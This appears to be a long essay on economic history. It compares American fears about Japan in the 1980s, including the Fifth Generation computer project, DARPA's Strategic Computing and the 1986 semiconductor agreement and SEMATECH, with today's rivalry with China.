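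Beijing has treated gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, in much the same way. In 2024 it generally banned their export to the United States. It has since suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, but still forbids exports to American military users, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Because the extensions are short, Beijing can renew its threat to restore the ban every couple of months.

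American pressure can hurt China more than it hurt Japan. Bruegel's economists think China is more vulnerable to protectionism than Japan ever was, because Japan earns a large income from its overseas investments while China depends on selling goods. By CSIS's figures, China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025. But China is also much more likely to retaliate, so Washington has to consider the harm retaliation could do to American factories and armed forces.

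### The Chinese reading of the Plaza Accord

Many Chinese commentators believe that the United States deliberately stopped Japan's rise and would like to do the same to China. In *America's 1980s Japanese lesson for today's China*, a column in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Lo credits Washington with stopping Japan's rise early and supposes that many Communist Party members have studied how it was done. Nair, who runs a think tank in Hong Kong, writes that it was "no small coincidence" that Japan's decline began around the time of the accord. He thinks the United States put Japan "back in its box" and can't do so again.

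Japan's slump began several years after the 1985 Plaza meeting, which fits badly with the claim that the meeting caused it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Japan's growth fell below 3 per cent only once between 1955 and 1990, in 1974. Japan therefore grew by at least 3 per cent in each of the five years after the meeting, and its share prices tripled in the second half of the 1980s. After the bubble burst, growth slowed from 3.3 per cent in 1991 to 0.8 per cent in 1992, and it averaged about 1 per cent a year from 1991 to 2002.

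A better version of the argument makes the Plaza Accord an indirect cause. The stronger yen hurt Japanese exporters, so the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to help them, and cheap credit fed the bubble in shares and land. This probably happened. But the German mark also rose steeply after 1985 without a comparable bubble, which suggests that a strong currency was not enough to cause one and that Japanese decisions mattered.

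Economists have mostly looked for domestic causes of Japan's long stagnation. Studies in Bruegel's review blame weak government spending, failing banks and earlier overinvestment. One study argues that the Bank of Japan raised interest rates too far at the end of the 1980s, and Bruegel's economists add that it then cut them too slowly, reaching zero only in 1999. In an influential 2002 paper, Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott traced the slowdown to weaker productivity growth. Later researchers found that Japan's least productive firms stayed in business when they should have closed. None of these explanations depends on an American plan, though none rules out that American pressure made the bubble somewhat larger.

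Chinese officials may act on the story even if it is mostly wrong. Bruegel's economists say that China has learned from Japan's experience and worked harder than Japan did to free itself from Western suppliers, especially in chips. If officials believe that a strong currency ruined Japan, they have one more reason to keep the renminbi weak. That policy brings large trade surpluses, which provoke more of the American anger that China's leaders want to avoid.

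### Japan on the American side

Japan is now part of the effort to hold China back. Schoff and Ito report that in December 2018 it effectively barred its government from buying Chinese telecommunications equipment. According to Lau, it has also joined the Netherlands in American-led limits on what China can buy, especially for making advanced chips.

American restrictions on technology and investment burden Japanese companies. Schoff and Ito give the example of a Japanese company that may need the US government's approval to send an algorithm written in its Silicon Valley laboratory to headquarters in Japan. They also describe how CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign purchases of American firms, stopped a Japanese company from selling a building-materials subsidiary to a Chinese buyer.

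China has also put pressure on Japan over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify sending Japanese forces. China then restricted exports of rare earths to Japan, and its foreign ministry says the controls are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). Johnson and Yoshida report that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes to 18. Japan protested in January (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). It has since joined the other G7 countries in a pledge to rely less on any single supplier of rare earths by 2030 (The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to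 Japan*, 2026). Japan, which Americans once accused of making them dependent, now has American support in its concern about depending on China.

### Whether the Japan precedent still counts

One response to these differences is to drop the comparison. Japan could not have overtaken the United States without a level of income per person that no country its size could be expected to sustain, and it had strong reasons to settle disputes with the country that protected it. China faces neither limit, so the excessive alarm about Japan is weak evidence that alarm about China is excessive too. Anyone who makes that argument still has to explain why China will also fall short.

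Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* defends the comparison with Japan. It recalls that by 1989 the American public saw Japan as nearly as great a threat as the heavily armed Soviet Union, and that the fear faded once Japan's economy stagnated. The article suggests that alarm about China may also fade as growth slows. It concedes that China has raised its military spending and may threaten Taiwan, but holds that the perceived threat is still mainly economic. That claim is the weak step in its argument, because the leading alarmists worry chiefly about power, and slower growth would not remove China's missiles or its claim to Taiwan.

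The differences between Japan and China can also be used to defend the comparison. If Americans say the same things about a dependent ally and a nuclear-armed rival, what they say can't depend much on which country they are talking about. In *Japan then, China now*, Roach (2019) quotes President Reagan saying in 1985 that when governments let firms copy American products, "it is stealing our future, and it is no longer free trade." The complaint could come from a speech about China today, and Roach concludes that Americans should have been examining their own country's part in the problem both times.

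This argument holds for only some of the language. Japan and China shared features that would lead an honest observer to make the same complaints, including large trade surpluses, low household spending and governments that favoured chosen industries. Repeating those complaints about China is therefore not evidence of American prejudice. The argument works better for claims about national character, such as Jack Anderson's, and for the American habit, seen with both countries, of assuming that a rapid rise in a rival's share of world output will continue.

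Japan's experience is a fair warning against that habit, and China's share had fallen by 2023 from its 2021 peak. But it is no guide to the risk of a war over Taiwan, because Japan made no claim to the island.

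## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response

The Fifth Generation project is the part of Japan's challenge that most resembles today's contest over AI. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, writes that its announcement "sparked a global AI arms race that ran for over a decade". Four Western programmes followed, with combined budgets more than six times what Japan had planned to spend.

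Japanese officials and professors presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Engineers had mostly defined earlier generations of computers by their components, such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, but the Japanese defined the fifth by its abilities. It would store knowledge, reason with it, and understand speech, writing and pictures, so that anyone could use it. Tohru Moto-oka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the project's main committee, wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being", according to Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*.

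### Machines for drawing conclusions

In April 1982 the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government computer scientist. Its 40 researchers, all under 35, were on loan from Japan's computer companies for three years. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", visited the institute. In a 1983 review, drafts of which survive in an archive of his laboratory's files (SAILDART 1983), he called the project "a tiny part of the total Japanese computer effort", though it was due to grow.

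The institute based its work on logic programming, which French and British researchers had invented. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas ordinary languages require step-by-step instructions. For example, given that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Carl's parent and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Carl is Ann's grandchild. Expert systems, the most successful AI programs of the day, drew conclusions in a similar way from hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had collected from doctors, chemists and other specialists.

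With many rules, a computer has to follow many possible chains of reasoning, most of which lead nowhere. Several processors can do some of this work at the same time. If Ann has five children, five processors can look for her grandchildren by each finding the children of one of them. The institute therefore wanted computers with many processors working in parallel. It measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. Gaines gives the targets as 30,000 inferences a second for a single-processor machine by December 1983, and eventually a billion a second for a parallel one.

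Gaines also complains that the press confused the Fifth Generation with a separate Japanese project, started three months earlier, to build a supercomputer for scientific arithmetic. The supercomputer project aimed for 10 billion operations a second, and its products could have competed directly with those of Cray, the leading American maker. The Fifth Generation's inference machines had no established market to take over, and their nearest American equivalents were specialised AI computers that sold in small numbers.

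Garvey puts the planned budget at $500 million over ten years. The government had spent a little under ¥57 billion by the time the work ended in the mid-1990s, or between $300 million and $400 million at the exchange rates of the period.

ICOT showed its results at a final conference in June 1992. It had developed a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system written in KL1, and several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. The fastest performed more than 100 million inferences a second, thousands of times the target for 1983 but only about a tenth of the eventual goal. ICOT also had experimental programs that proved theorems, analysed proteins and reasoned about legal cases. No machine could hold an ordinary conversation, and no company was selling computers of this kind in large numbers. The government paid for two more years of work, partly to make the software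 run on ordinary computers, and ICOT gave it away.

### The book and its reviewers

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* (1983) made the project famous in the United States. As Garvey summarises it, they argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of wealth. Japan had few raw materials, so in their view it had no choice but to dominate computing and build an industry that sold knowledge. If it succeeded, it would become the world's leading industrial power. They wanted a large American project in response and called it "essential to the national defense".

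Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* (1983) called for research rather than tariffs, unlike many complaints about Japanese cars and chips. COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, called the book "more a call to arms" than an attempt to scare readers into supporting trade barriers.

The weak step in the argument was inferring Japan's success from its motive. A country that badly needs a knowledge industry may still fail to build one, and 40 engineers working on an open research problem were little evidence that Japan would succeed.

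McCarthy reviewed the book for Reason, a libertarian magazine. He thought that building parallel logic machines was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but he doubted that computers could be made intelligent within ten years, because some of the goals needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common-sense reasoning, his own field, the answer was "no-one". He also mocked talk of a fight to the death in which "only one computer industry can survive, theirs or ours".

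McCarthy opposed an American crash programme for the same reason. He argued that the Apollo programme had worked because its managers could plan the whole project in advance and cut whatever was not in the plan, but that doing the same would be disastrous in a field where nobody knew which research would matter. He wanted the government to fund the best of researchers' own proposals. That would have suited McCarthy, whose laboratory had long depended on Pentagon money, but his objection to a fixed plan was still sound.

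Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was much angrier. The Fifth Generation had warned intellectuals who ignored computers, and in The New York Review of Books that October he compared this warning to Nazi propaganda. He complained that the book alluded to its critics without naming them, and that it gave no real reason, other than a military one, for an American programme on the scale of the Moon landing. He feared that students would end up building weapons without quite knowing it. He also objected to the book's picture of a robot that would keep old people company and pretend to enjoy their stories.

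In December the magazine printed a letter from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, along with Weizenbaum's answer (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum). Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the robot was an obvious joke and that their friends were bored with Weizenbaum's complaints. They did not answer his charge that they had credited the mathematician John von Neumann with an argument against machine intelligence that von Neumann had apparently never published.

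Most of Weizenbaum's review was about the kind of society he wanted, so the later fate of the Japanese project could not prove him right or wrong. But he also predicted that the Japanese would build "some remarkable hardware" that was not radically ahead of American designs, and thought they had little hope of giving computers judgement or understanding in the usual sense. He and McCarthy were largely right, and both wrote in 1983, when the alarm was at its height and the project's outcome was not yet known.

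### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

The largest American response was Strategic Computing, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from 1983 to 1993. It cost $1.0 billion on top of the agency's existing computing budget. Roland and Shiman (2002) had access to many of the programme's records and interviewed the people who ran it for their book *Strategic Computing*.

In their account, Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that universities had been short of money since the 1970s. His suggestion for a big new programme reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. The Japanese announced their project at the same time by coincidence.

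Kahn and his colleagues changed the justification as they rewrote the proposal. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. Japan had already overtaken the United States in memory chips, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. The summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), names neither country. It says that American forces rely on computers to hold their ground "against larger forces", which almost certainly did not mean Japan's forces in 1983.

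Cooper and Kahn also emphasised different things to different audiences. They began with money for research and equipment when they spoke to computer scientists. They told the armed services about a robot vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Members of Congress worried most about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper what the Japanese had done to the car industry, and thought DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

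Cooper did not share this fear. He had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, admitting that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said this years afterwards, when the Japanese project already looked like a failure, and Garvey notes that many American experts falsely claimed in hindsight that they had never been frightened. Cooper's admission is still credible because it reflects badly on him.

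The case for Strategic Computing therefore rested on both the Soviet Union and Japan. President Reagan was expanding the defence budget because of the Soviet Union, which is also why DARPA promised military machines. Japan made Congress eager to fund the programme, but neither rival gave Kahn the idea. Roland and Shiman think it is futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of these circumstances, though DARPA would probably have received more money for computing anyway, given how fast military research was growing.

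### What Strategic Computing produced

DARPA's goals were at least as ambitious as ICOT's. The Army's robot vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way, inspect a target and report back. Planners estimated it would need about 6,500 rules and a computer that could apply 7,000 of them a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

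Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of software for IBM's System/360 computers, doubted that AI was ready for this. In 1984 he was on a Defense Science Board panel that reviewed military uses of the new computers, and he warned about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". He recommended instead supporting powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving quickly.

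DARPA never got the robot vehicle or the pilot's assistant it had promised. Programmers could build an expert system for one job, but not the general-purpose reasoning software the plan depended on. The managers also failed to integrate the program's parts. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into separate hardware and software offices, and the hardware office pursued faster computers for scientific problems.

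Some of the components worked very well. By about 1990 the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from the new company Thinking Machines, had more than 65,000 processors and could sustain 7 billion arithmetic operations a second. In 1989 the speech system Sphinx recognised a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to the speed of normal speech. The planning program DART cut the time needed to organise a military deployment from days or weeks to hours, and in 1990 the Army used it to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

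The hardware was less successful commercially. Parallel computers were hard to program, and in 1993 the General Accounting Office criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware and favouring Thinking Machines and Intel. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies set up their own response, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had written to computer company presidents to warn them about Japan. Partly because of his warnings, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in early 1982. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies and a former intelligence chief, Admiral Bobby Inman, in charge. Members paid to join, chose which research to support, and got exclusive use of the resulting patents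 for three years. They spent about $300 million over the next eight years on software, computer architecture, chip packaging and design tools.

Cooperation among competitors could break antitrust law. IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC, apparently because the Justice Department had only recently ended its antitrust cases against them. In 1984, partly because of MCC, Congress reduced the penalties that such research groups risked. McCarthy, who disliked government plans, welcomed MCC. Its best-known project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, a problem that nobody at ICOT was working on. Cyc did not give computers common sense, and the members closed MCC around 2000.

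Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, whose committee recommended it in 1982. It ran from 1983 to 1988 and cost about £350 million, or $500 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies most of the rest. Companies and universities worked together on chips, software engineering, expert systems and human-computer interfaces. They learned to cooperate, and official evaluators thought much of the research was good, but the programme did not make British computer companies competitive again. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

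The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was the largest of the four, at $1.5 billion over its first five years. The Community paid half and the participants paid the rest. ESPRIT supported joint research on chips, software, advanced information processing, office systems and factory automation, and it required companies from different member states to work together. It left behind research networks and some common technical standards but did not produce a European rival to IBM or Intel.

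| Programme | Years | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | $500 million planned | Parallel computers for logical inference |
| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–93 | $1.0 billion | Intelligent machines for the armed forces |
| MCC, US companies | from 1983 | $300 million in eight years | Shared industrial research |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–88 | $500 million | Joint research by companies and universities |
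| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984–88 | $1.5 billion | Joint research across borders |

The Western total is $3.3 billion, but much of it paid for research on ordinary chips and software that had little to do with the Fifth Generation. Western governments were reacting to Japan's industrial record as much as to the project itself. Gaines writes that the plan was credible because Japan had already done well in cars and semiconductors.

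Planning for the Western programmes began before *The Fifth Generation* came out. By then Norris had held his meeting, Kahn had written his first draft and Alvey's committee had reported. Garvey therefore seems to overstate Feigenbaum's part in the response, though the book may have increased the funding, particularly from Congress. Garvey also says that the size of Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT, but the Community agreed on a pilot phase of ESPRIT in December 1982, before DARPA had announced anything.

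### What Japan had and had not promised

American computer scientists later remembered the Fifth Generation as a failure. Garvey disputes this in the *Pacific Historical Review*. He describes the project as open, international, and free of military influence and the profit motive. He also says its planners never intended to sell any of the technology, so not conquering the world computer market was not a failure. An earlier draft of McCarthy's review, also in SAILDART, supports him on openness. ICOT held conferences, published a journal in English, and welcomed foreign visitors, which is hard to reconcile with a secret bid for supremacy.

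Donahue writes in *The Next Generation Computer* that "AI" meant somewhat different things in Japan and the United States. The Japanese were more concerned with how computers would fit into society and the economy, and American visitors who looked for their own research goals in Tokyo didn't find them.

Garvey's defence is right about products but goes too far if it means that the project had no commercial purpose. The ministry that funded it was responsible for Japanese industry, and the engineers were due to return to computer companies. Gaines thought the plan made sense as a way to find buyers for chips, since factories would soon make far more than businesses could use and the industry needed computers that households would want. Even Donahue describes the project as an effort to overtake the American computer industry. Americans reasonably saw it as a long-term competitor, but they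 were wrong to treat a small, speculative research project as a product about to go on sale.

The project also failed in ways unrelated to sales, to which Garvey's point does not apply. Moto-oka had spoken of matching human intelligence, and ICOT came nowhere near it. Its parallel machines worked, as McCarthy had predicted, but missed the highest speed target.

Meanwhile, Japan did become a serious competitor in supercomputers, which the press had confused with the Fifth Generation. In November 1993 a machine Fujitsu built for Japan's national aerospace laboratory ranked first on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers.

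### Why the AI challenge ended

Technical problems, rather than competition from a Western programme, held back the Fifth Generation. DARPA spent more money trying to build reasoning machines and met the same difficulty. People had to write down the knowledge by hand, and faster machines could not make up for what they left out. The special hardware also soon became obsolete. As Brooks had predicted, progress came from ordinary microprocessors, which improved so fast that cheap general-purpose computers could run the same programs well enough. This also hurt American makers of specialised AI computers.

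Even if the United States had done nothing, the Japanese would still have had fast inference machines and too little knowledge to put in them. Defenders of the alarm about Japan say the threat receded because the West responded, but that explanation doesn't work for AI.

The West did gain from its response, however. According to a 1980s paper that the Nautilus Institute (2012) has since put online, the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for better computers. Public spending produced parallel computers, speech recognition and many trained researchers. Some of the research might have waited years for funding without the Japanese announcement.

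But the right comparison is with other uses of the money. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead. DARPA had helped to create the internet, and Kahn in particular knew how much networks could do, but the race with Japan drew the agency's attention to a kind of machine that neither side could build.

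## Computer chips: whether American policy reversed Japan's lead

Defenders of the alarm about Japan point mainly to chips, because Japanese firms took over most of the memory chip market, while Japan's Fifth Generation computers never found a market. Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones, the US government intervened, and American firms regained the lead in sales in the early 1990s. The case for crediting the intervention with the recovery depends largely on when the recovery came and which chips it involved.

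At the end of the 1970s American firms had more than 60 per cent of world chip sales and Japanese firms less than 30. By mid-1985 each had about 45 per cent, according to Irwin, and then Japan went ahead. Its share peaked at about half in 1988, when the American share was a little over a third. By 1993 American firms were narrowly in front again. The shift was much larger in DRAMs, a type of memory chip, where the American share fell from 70 per cent to 20 between 1978 and 1986 while Japan's rose from under 30 per cent to 75.

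### How Japanese firms won the memory market

DRAM generations are named for their capacity, so a 64K chip holds about 64,000 bits. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999) gives the highest share that each country's firms reached in each generation, excluding the chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves.

| DRAM generation | Introduced | Highest American share | Highest Japanese share |
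|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1973 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1976 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1979 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1982 | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1985 | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | 2% | 98% |

American firms lost much of this ground after slumps. They cut investment in 1974–75 and could not fill their orders when demand surged in 1977. Even IBM had to buy DRAMs from outside. Japanese firms had the capacity, and by 1979 they had 40 per cent of the market for 16K chips. They kept investing through the next slump as well, and by the end of 1981 they had 70 per cent of the 64K market. Their parent companies often had close ties to a bank, which helped them keep building factories while losing money.

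Engineering choices mattered too. For the 64K chip, Japanese firms scaled up a process they already knew, while American firms tried radical new designs. Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor had production problems. Japanese firms also had more experience with CMOS, a low-power type of circuit, because they sold so many chips to calculator makers. By 1983–84 CMOS had become cheaper than the circuits American firms preferred, and much of what the Americans had learned became obsolete.

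MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits* lists other proposed explanations for the American decline, including short-term thinking, neglect of workers and the high cost of capital. A trade agreement could do little about these problems, except perhaps by raising prices enough to pay for more American investment.

### The dumping complaints

Shipments of small computers had grown fivefold since 1981, but in 1985 they fell by 8 per cent. DRAM sales fell by about 60 per cent, and the price of a 256K chip dropped from $31 to $3 in little more than a year. Intel, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stopped making DRAMs, and Mostek went bankrupt. Among American firms, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, still made DRAMs for sale to others. A federal working group later attributed three-quarters of the American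 firms' lost revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese firms lost money and laid off workers too.

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a Section 301 petition arguing that Japan's market was closed, because American firms had 83 per cent of sales at home and 55 per cent in Europe but only 11 per cent in Japan. Sceptical economists in the administration noted that the association had identified no Japanese barrier still in force. By the association's own figures, foreign firms had nearly 20 per cent of the Japanese market, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for their own use.

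Ten days after the petition, Micron filed a dumping complaint about 64K DRAMs. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power and that users can erase and reprogram. In December the Commerce Department opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above. Clyde Prestowitz had proposed it as "shock treatment" to give American negotiators leverage.

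Under American law, a foreign firm dumps when it sells in the United States below "fair value", which is normally its price at home. If the home price is below cost, officials estimate what the product costs to make and add a profit of at least 8 per cent. For example, if they put a chip's full cost at $2.50 and add 20 cents of profit, its fair value is $2.70. If a glut has pushed the market price down to $2.00, a firm selling at that price is dumping by 70 cents, a margin of 35 per cent. This is so even if American firms are also selling at $2.00 and making one more chip in an existing factory costs only 50 cents.

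A finding of dumping in a slump is poor evidence that a firm is trying to ruin its rivals. The US Commerce Department found an average margin of about 21 per cent for 64K DRAMs, and preliminary margins of up to 109 per cent for larger DRAMs and 188 per cent for EPROMs. Officials could verify 64K profit figures from only one Japanese firm, which had earned more than 8 per cent in the first half of 1985.

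The findings were still a powerful threat, because duties would follow almost automatically. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not open its market. Japan settled shortly before midnight on 30 July, a day before the deadline.

### The agreement of 1986

Under the Semiconductor Agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese firm's chips every quarter, using cost figures that the firm had to supply. Because each firm had its own minimum, a more efficient firm could still undercut the others.

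American chipmakers feared that a price floor in the United States alone would send cheap Japanese chips to Europe and the rest of Asia, where the American companies also competed. Under the agreement, Japan would therefore monitor the prices of its exports to other countries "in order to prevent dumping". American officials took this as a duty to stop such dumping, but MITI later denied that Japan had accepted one.

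The agreement's public text was vague about foreign sales in Japan, but a secret letter was more specific. In it, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 per cent at the time, and said that this "can be realized". Washington treated the letter as a promise and Tokyo did not, and neither could settle the dispute in public by producing the letter.

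MITI could not fix prices directly, so it pressed firms to make and export less. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 per cent cut in output. The American industry association complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages, although lower output was the natural way to raise prices. Prestowitz, who had wanted tough action, called it "the supreme irony" that American free-traders were asking Japan to form a cartel. *U.S.-Japan Trade War*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, compared the result to OPEC, the cartel of oil producers. The economist Baldwin likewise argued in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1990) that an agreement meant to promote free trade did the reverse, because the price floor reduced capacity and raised prices worldwide.

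In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum prices, and American negotiators showed the invoices to Japan. On 17 April President Reagan imposed Section 301 tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials chose products that the big chip companies made and for which Americans could mostly find substitutes. They counted $135 million of the total as punishment for dumping in other countries and $165 million for the lack of progress on sales in Japan.

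The second charge was harsh, since the five-year target was less than eight months old. The tariffs frightened Japanese firms into obeying MITI, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. Washington lifted the tariffs imposed for dumping during 1987 but kept the rest until 1991.

### Who paid for higher chip prices

Chips get cheaper to make as a factory gains experience, but the Commerce Department based its first price floors on old cost data. The floors were much too high, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips were cheaper in Asia, and people told stories of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and driving them over the border. The department lowered the floors for the next quarter, but the price of a 256K chip, which would normally have kept falling, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988.

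Booming demand for computers was the main cause of the second rise. But MITI's limits had also discouraged firms from building capacity, and Irwin cites evidence that the limits had made it easier for Japanese firms to act together to keep prices up. The price floors were most expensive where few American suppliers were left. EPROMs were subject to the same system of floors, but their price did not jump. American firms had never stopped making them, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market.

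American computer makers paid the higher prices and complained that they could not get enough chips. This was close to what the Defense Science Board had feared. Ding and Dafoe would call DRAMs strategic because few suppliers controlled a product that buyers could hardly replace. But the shortage came partly from a policy meant to reduce American dependence on Japan.

Much of the money went to the Japanese firms that the agreement was supposed to restrain. Market analysts put Japanese profits on one-megabit DRAMs at $1.2 billion in 1988. Higher prices also helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea enter the market faster, because the agreement did not cover them. The American firms that gained in DRAMs were Texas Instruments, which made as much as 60 per cent of its profits from them in 1988, and Micron, whose sales grew sixfold in two years.

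In a rough calculation that Irwin reports, Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million. They estimated that it added about 2,300 American chip jobs, at a cost to buyers of more than $500,000 per job. By another rough estimate, one computer manufacturing job was lost for each DRAM job saved.

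In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group of computer makers, which opposed the price floors. The Heritage Foundation urged President George H. W. Bush not to renew the agreement, warning of "addiction to trade protection". The computer makers and chipmakers then reached a compromise, and a new agreement in June 1991 dropped the price floors but kept the 20 per cent target. This time the target was in the public text, with a statement that it was not a guarantee.

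### SEMATECH

In August 1987 American chip companies set up SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its 14 members included IBM, AT&T, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard, AMD and Micron. The Pentagon paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. The 400 technical staff, more than half of them on loan from the members, looked for better ways of making chips, including ways to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.8 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). SEMATECH did not design or sell chips itself.

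Each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent, and small companies objected. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms, and in 1988 it turned away the Japanese company NEC, which had a factory in the United States.

At first SEMATECH bought equipment and tested it on its own production lines. From about 1990 it put more of its money into the American companies that built the equipment. Spending on projects with them rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of $233 million, in 1991. Micron and LSI Logic announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH was giving grants to equipment makers instead of developing processes for advanced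 chips. The other members wanted strong American suppliers, since many chipmakers could benefit from a better machine. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a paper that treats SEMATECH as an example for other industries, reports that about 80 per cent of its research money went to projects expected to give usable results within one to three years.

Sematech's members were mostly satisfied. Intel estimated that it saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, while contributing about $17 million a year. The General Accounting Office concluded in 1992 that a consortium like Sematech could help improve an industry's technological position. Federal funding ended by agreement in 1996, and foreign firms later joined.

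### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of how SEMATECH might work. Under the "commitment" explanation, members agree to fund research that helps the whole industry, which none would fund alone because rivals would benefit too, so their total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" explanation, members stop repeating one another's work, so their spending should fall. For example, if 14 firms each plan the same $10 million test, they can do it once, share the results and save $130 million.

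They collected figures from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies classified as chipmakers, six of which had belonged to SEMATECH. They calculated each company's annual research spending as a percentage of sales, then estimated how much membership changed that percentage. The estimate allowed for the previous year's percentage, the company's age, lasting differences between companies, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

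Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH members spent about 1.4 percentage points less of their sales on research than they otherwise would have. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 per cent of their $20.7 billion in sales. By this estimate, they would have spent 12 per cent without SEMATECH, or about $300 million more. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members probably spent less because they shared research, and that this gave no reason for a subsidy, because firms gain from sharing research without one. Membership also seemed to raise profits, but the estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

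In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang of the University of Texas re-examined the data and found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. The results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were also swapped in the published tables, and one of the main estimates was a hundred times too large. With these errors corrected, membership made almost no difference to research spending when every company counted equally. When companies counted in proportion to their assets, the drop was still about 1.5 points, even when the sample included only companies that made integrated circuits. Other methods gave results too uncertain to use. The saving is therefore plausible for the larger members but hard to establish for the others.

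They also disputed the reasoning about subsidies, since sharing can lead to research that nobody would otherwise do. Suppose two firms each need the same $60 million of preliminary work, plus $30 million of their own development, to earn $75 million. Alone, each would lose $15 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million and makes a $15 million profit. Sharing therefore raises total research spending from nothing to $120 million.

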